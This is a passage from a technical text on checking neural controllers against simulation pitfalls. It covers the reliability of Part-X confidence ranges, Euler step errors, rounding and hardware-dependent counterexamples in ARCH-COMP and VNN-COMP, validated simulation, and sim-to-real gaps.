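The falsification category of ARCH-COMP asks its participants for probability statements too. In 2026 only Part-X, the second optimiser in Ψ-TaLiRo, supplied them. It divides the input space into regions, fits a statistical model of the robustness in each one, and reports a 95% confidence range for the share of inputs that violate the requirement. Khandait and colleagues publish these ranges without analysing them in depth. The other results of the competition allow a rough check:

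| Requirement | Part-X's range for the violating share | Attempts in which Part-X found a violation | Attempts in which random inputs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below a speed of 120 (fixed format) | 0 to 0.056% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Cars in a line keep their distance, CCx (fixed format) | 0 to 0 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| F-16 fighter avoids the ground | 0 to 0 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fuel control, AFC27 (fixed format) | 59% to 73% | 10 of 10, none confirmed | 0 of 10 |

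Only the first range fits the other evidence. For the line of cars, Part-X reported that no inputs violate the requirement, although it had found violations in every attempt. For the fuel controller, it reported that most inputs violate the requirement, yet random testing found no violations in ten attempts. If 59% of the inputs violated it, the first few simulations would almost certainly have found one.

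The F-16 is the most worrying case, because Part-X found no violation and its range also indicated none. Random inputs produced one after 147 simulations on average, so roughly 0.7% of the starting conditions lead to a crash. The teams ran their own experiments, and the organisers couldn't yet re-run inputs for this model, so differing set-ups may explain some of the difference between these results.

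Part-X used at most 2,000 simulations per attempt. By the rule of three, 2,000 clean random runs would justify an upper bound of 0.15% on the probability of failure. Part-X can report a smaller figure because its model also predicts the robustness between the simulated inputs. These predictions are useful if the robustness changes smoothly, but Part-X assumes only that it is locally continuous. A narrow dip between two samples satisfies that assumption and does not appear in the model, as with the spike in the cart's controller. For randomly drawn inputs, counting clean runs gives a weaker but safer bound, because it holds whatever the shape of the robustness.

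## When the simulation itself is wrong

A single violating run can refute a proof only if the true system could produce that run. A simulator approximates the system's runs, so it can show a violation that the true system doesn't have or miss one that it does. People who trust proofs more than runs can therefore fairly object that the error may be in the simulation.

### Steps that are too long

A simulator advances a continuous system in small time steps. The simplest method, forward Euler, assumes that the rate of change stays constant during a step, so it adds the step length times the current rate to the state. ARCH-COMP's category for neural controllers defines its benchmarks in continuous time, and Sasaki and colleagues use forward Euler to derive discrete-time versions. The two versions are different systems, so a run of one doesn't prove or disprove a claim about the other.

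The spiralling system from earlier, with rates of change −0.1x + 2y for x and −0.5x − 0.1y for y, shows how large the error can get. It starts at x = 0 and y = 0.9, and there is a wall at x = 2. Because V = x²/4 + y² falls all the time from 0.81, x can never exceed 1.8. An Euler simulation with steps of half a second gives a different picture:

| Time in seconds | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
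| True x | 0 | 0.82 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 1.34 |
| Simulated x | 0 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 2.21 | 2.23 |
| True V | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Simulated V | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.43 |

The simulated run goes through the wall after 1.5 seconds, and the Lyapunov function V grows by 15% at every step. Both results are wrong because each Euler step follows a straight line where the true path curves inward, and so ends too far out. An engineer who trusted this run would reject a true safety claim and a valid Lyapunov function.

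Halving the step to 0.25 removes the false crossing, since x then peaks at 1.87, but V still grows. V falls only with steps shorter than about 0.2. A violation that disappears when the step is halved is probably false, so halving the step is a good test to run before reporting a violation. Checking V's rate of change from the plant's equations avoids the problem, because that rate is negative even at the wrong states the Euler run reaches.

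Long steps can also hide a violation. Suppose a state x starts at 0.5 and grows at a rate equal to x, and the wall is at 1.2. After one second the true value is 1.36, but two half-second Euler steps give 0.75 and then 1.125, so the simulated run looks safe.

Most simulators use more accurate methods than Euler and adjust their steps automatically. Their errors are usually tiny, but the simulators only estimate these errors and don't guarantee a bound on them. Repeating a simulation with the same method and step repeats the same error. The re-runs by Khandait and colleagues in ARCH-COMP's falsification category therefore confirm only that the violation occurs in the reference simulator.

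### Violations between two samples

An exact simulation can still miss a violation if the engineer reads it too rarely. With the wall in the spiralling example moved to x = 1.5, reading the exact run once a second gives 0, 1.37, 1.34 and then lower values, all safe. But x is beyond the wall from about 1.23 to 1.72 seconds.

This matters for discrete-time certificates, which cover only the states at the steps. With a one-second step, a certificate could correctly prove that x stays at or below 1.5 at every step of this run, even though the machine hits the wall between two steps.

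The engineer can use a speed limit on x to bound how much she could have missed between readings. If x changes by at most M per second and the readings are h seconds apart, x can exceed the average of two consecutive readings by at most M·h/2 between them. In the example M is about 1.81, so x could have reached 2.26 between the readings at one and two seconds. With readings every 0.01 seconds, the margin shrinks to 0.009, and she can call the run clean if every reading is at least that far from the wall. Khandait and colleagues list a sample step of 0.01 seconds for seven of their models.

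She can also have the simulator record the largest x over all its internal steps. The pacemaker model in the same competition has a similar output, a running count of paces, which should include paces that fall between readings.

### Rounding

Computers store most decimal numbers with a small error, so a simulation can misjudge a run that ends exactly on a limit. Suppose a cart without a controller receives pushes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and is unsafe only beyond 0.6. It stops at exactly 0.6, which is safe. A program that adds the pushes from left to right in double precision gets 0.6000000000000001 and reports a violation, while one that adds the last two first gets 0.6 and reports none. Each unit of a neural network also adds up many products, and different processors and software libraries may add them in different orders.

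Rounding errors can also grow during a run. If the distance between nearby runs of an unstable plant grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every second, a rounding error takes about 37 seconds to reach 1 in double precision, and about 17 seconds in single precision, which many networks use. After that, the simulated run may be far from the true run from the same starting state, so it can no longer refute a reachable set, though it can still refute a one-step condition.

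### Validated simulation

A validated simulation avoids these errors by computing an interval around the state instead of a single value. The state that moves away from 0 at a speed equal to x, starting from 0.5, is simple enough to do by hand with the same half-second steps:

1. Find a range that x can't leave during the first step. The range from 0.5 to 1 works, because the speed is at most 1 inside it, and so x rises by at most 0.5.
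2. Bound the error of the Euler step, which is half the square of the step length times the acceleration at some moment in the step. The acceleration here also equals x, so it lies between 0.5 and 1, and the error lies between 0.0625 and 0.125.
3. Add the error to Euler's 0.75. After half a second, x is between 0.8125 and 0.875.
4. Repeat this from every value in that interval. After one second, x is between 1.32 and 1.53.

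The whole interval is beyond the wall at 1.2, which proves the violation that plain Euler missed with the same step. A program doing this also rounds the lower ends down and the upper ends up, and with a neural controller it must bound the commands for all states in the interval. If the wall lies inside the final interval, the result is undecided and the engineer needs shorter steps or a more accurate method.

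Two of the four tools in ARCH-COMP's 2026 category for neural controllers handle violations by enclosing the run with reachability analysis. CORA simulates random runs first and encloses one that breaks the requirement because, as its developers put it, "simulations are not sound". JuliaReach starts from a chosen point and computes the enclosure from the outset, using polynomials in time with an interval for the remaining error. CROWN-Reach has a falsifier based on sampling, and its developers describe several of its violations as plain simulations.

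The table gives the violations that Sasaki and colleagues report for these three tools, with the time each took in seconds. In the last five rows, a neural collision-avoidance system advises a pilot who starts in a descent. The competition lets tools assume that the pilot always chooses either the middle or the most dangerous of the allowed accelerations.

| Violated requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
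|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Airplane | 6.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Descent at 25.5 ft/s, middle acceleration | 0.065 | 0.030 | 0.0003 |
| Descent at 28.5 ft/s, middle acceleration | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.0003 |
| Descent at 22.5 ft/s, worst acceleration | 0.061 | 0.204 | – |
| Descent at 25.5 ft/s, worst acceleration | 0.042 | 0.030 | – |
| Descent at 28.5 ft/s, worst acceleration | 0.032 | 0.040 | – |

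A validated run takes little time because it starts from a single point. JuliaReach refuted the requirement for one double-pendulum controller in 0.4 seconds. To prove the requirement for the other, it had to split the starting states into 72 boxes, and the proof took nearly 14 minutes. The refutation also worked with a much looser error tolerance, 0.01 instead of a billionth.

The aircraft benchmark needs validation least. Its model uses a simple formula for each one-second step, so there is no integration error, and CROWN-Reach refuted these cases by random simulation alone. The remaining risk is that the simulator omits some behavior. At 22.5 feet per second, both CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system for a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration and refuted it for one who always chooses the worst. JuliaReach's program for this benchmark simulates only the middle choice, so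 its proof at that speed doesn't cover the worst-case pilot.

Validated computation can also refute a claim of stability, which an ordinary finite run can't do because it can show only that the system almost returns to an earlier state. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) studied neural controllers for simple reinforcement learning tasks. The controllers scored well on average but still had many persistent runs with low scores. Computer-assisted proofs showed that such runs exist, and in some cases that they repeat exactly. A run that returns exactly to an earlier state away from the goal never settles, so it would refute a stability claim for every state it passes through.

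### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

In 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP found that some counterexamples violated a condition on one kind of hardware but not on another, as Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. Kaulen and colleagues attribute this to floating-point rounding and write that they had not noticed the problem in earlier years.

The organisers therefore scored the competition twice. In the first scoring, an input counted as a counterexample only if it violated the condition when they ran it on their own machine. In the second, it could miss by up to one millionth. The table shows how many wrong answers each tool had in the main track:

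| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The total rose from 62 to 495, entirely because of answers of "holds" that had counted as correct in the first scoring. The number of violations credited to each tool stayed the same. A difference of one millionth thus decided whether 433 claimed proofs were scored as right or wrong. Only the fifth and sixth places in the ranking changed, but someone relying on one of those proofs would want to know which scoring was right, and they can't learn that from the competition. Some of the conditions may be barely true and others barely false.

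The 2026 rules stop such near misses from penalising another tool's proof, but they don't resolve the underlying question. Ladner and colleagues concede that their reference software also rounds, so it may disagree with the exact arithmetic that many verifiers assume. Requiring the same software makes the results repeatable, but they still depend on the implementation. They can also depend on the hardware, because the organisers run the software on the processor of whichever machine type the team chose. Kaulen and colleagues suggest looking for counterexamples that hold on all hardware, which in practice means inputs that violate the property by some margin.

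### Replay on the deployed computer

Rounding affects proofs as well as simulation runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a proof about a network in exact arithmetic need not hold for the network as deployed.

Unlike the competition's organisers, an engineer knows which computer will run her controller. She can run the deployed program on that computer, feed it states from a simulated plant, and check the certificate on the commands it returns. This replay uses the real rounding and order of additions. It also exposes mistakes made in converting the network to the deployed format, and late commands if the plant is simulated in real time. If the deployed computer and her desktop give different results about a violation, the deployed computer's result counts. Some graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, so she should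 repeat borderline cases.

The replay still covers only the states it visits, and the plant is still simulated. Covering the other states requires a proof whose margin exceeds any possible rounding error. If rounding changes each computed value of V by at most e, it changes the difference between V at one state and V at the next by at most 2e, so a condition on that difference that holds everywhere by more than 2e still holds despite this rounding. *A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (2020) describes a tool that computes a bound like e in a fraction of a second for a small network approximating a pendulum's Lyapunov function. The bound covers only that network, so the engineer would also need bounds for the controller and for the arithmetic that produces the next state.

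### When the simulator differs from the plant

Even exact integration of the wrong equations gives the wrong run. Falsification tools that search a surrogate face a mild form of this problem. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a tool that uses a neural network as its surrogate and, like ARIsTEO, tests each failure it finds there on the original model. If the original model's run is safe, the tool removes that point from the search and tries again. This may not help much, because the next failure it finds may be right beside the old one and just as false. And if the surrogate wrongly shows a dangerous input as safe, the tool has no failure to replay and doesn't detect the error.

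The same asymmetry appears between simulators and real machines. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) describes tests on a small rover whose neural controller steers by camera. A program searched for patches of noise that alter few pixels of the camera image but change the steering a lot. The researchers ran the patches in a simulator, then tried some of them on the real rover. Of the patches that made the simulated rover fail, 95% also made the real one fail. But 33% of the patches that made the real rover fail had caused no failure in the simulator.

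This supports using replay to refute claims about a controller but counts against using it to confirm them. The evidence comes from one robot and one kind of disturbance, though, and both percentages depend on which patches Sohail and colleagues selected for the physical tests. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) adds that a failure may be more or less severe on the real system than in simulation, and suggests combining simulated tests with a small amount of hardware data.

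Engineers can also measure the mismatch and include it in the proof. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) treats the difference between a simple model and a detailed simulator as an extra disturbance whose limit depends on the state and the command. For the heavier cart from earlier, only half of each command takes effect, so the model's error is half the command, or 0.05·|x|. The worst next position from |x| = r is then 0.9r + 0.1 + 0.05r. This stays within r only if r is at least 2, so 2 − |x| is a valid barrier but 1 − |x| no longer is. The result is correct for the heavier cart, which approaches position 2 under a steady push of 0.1.

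Sangeerth and colleagues tried their method on a pendulum and a wheeled robot, both in simulators. They therefore measured the gap between two models, and the proof applies to the real machine only if the detailed simulator is accurate. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measures the gap between the simulator and hardware. It adds this gap to the simulator as uncertainty, draws random runs, and takes the worst safety value among them as a level that a new run will probably stay above. The controllers then succeeded in every hardware demonstration, on a robot test bed and on a four-legged robot. This is encouraging, but the guarantee is probabilistic, so the limits on what clean runs can show apply to it too.

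A robot can also complete its task on hardware while its safety claim fails. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a robot arm may still place objects accurately after the move from simulation while exceeding its force limit, or while its emergency intervention comes too late. Hardware tests should therefore record the quantities in the certificate as well as task success.

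### What a log of the real plant adds

A log from the real machine shows the effects of the actual friction, delays and pushes, including ones that nobody thought to model. Even a log made with an older controller is useful, because the plant is the same. The engineer can feed each recorded state and command into the plant's equations and compare the predicted next state with the recorded one. This would reveal the heavier cart within a few steps if the commands are large enough to stand out from the pushes. She can't use the old log to replay a certificate for the new closed loop, because the new controller would have given different commands and visited different states.

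Sensor errors limit what she can conclude. Suppose the cart's position sensor is off by up to 0.01. She recovers each push by subtracting 0.9 times one reading from the next, so the recovered push can be off by 0.01 + 0.009 = 0.019. A recovered push of 0.1 could come from any real push between 0.081 and 0.119, so it doesn't prove that the limit of 0.09 in the mistaken proof is wrong. With a sensor accurate to 0.001, any recovered push above 0.092 would prove it. She must also allow for sensor error when she checks the certificate on logged states, or she will report violations that are only sensor noise.

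Logs also mostly cover normal operation. An operator who sees a machine heading for a wall will usually stop it, so the log ends just before the states she most wants to see. In a simulator, she can start at the edge of the certified set and repeat the strongest push as often as she likes, without risking a real cart hitting the wall.
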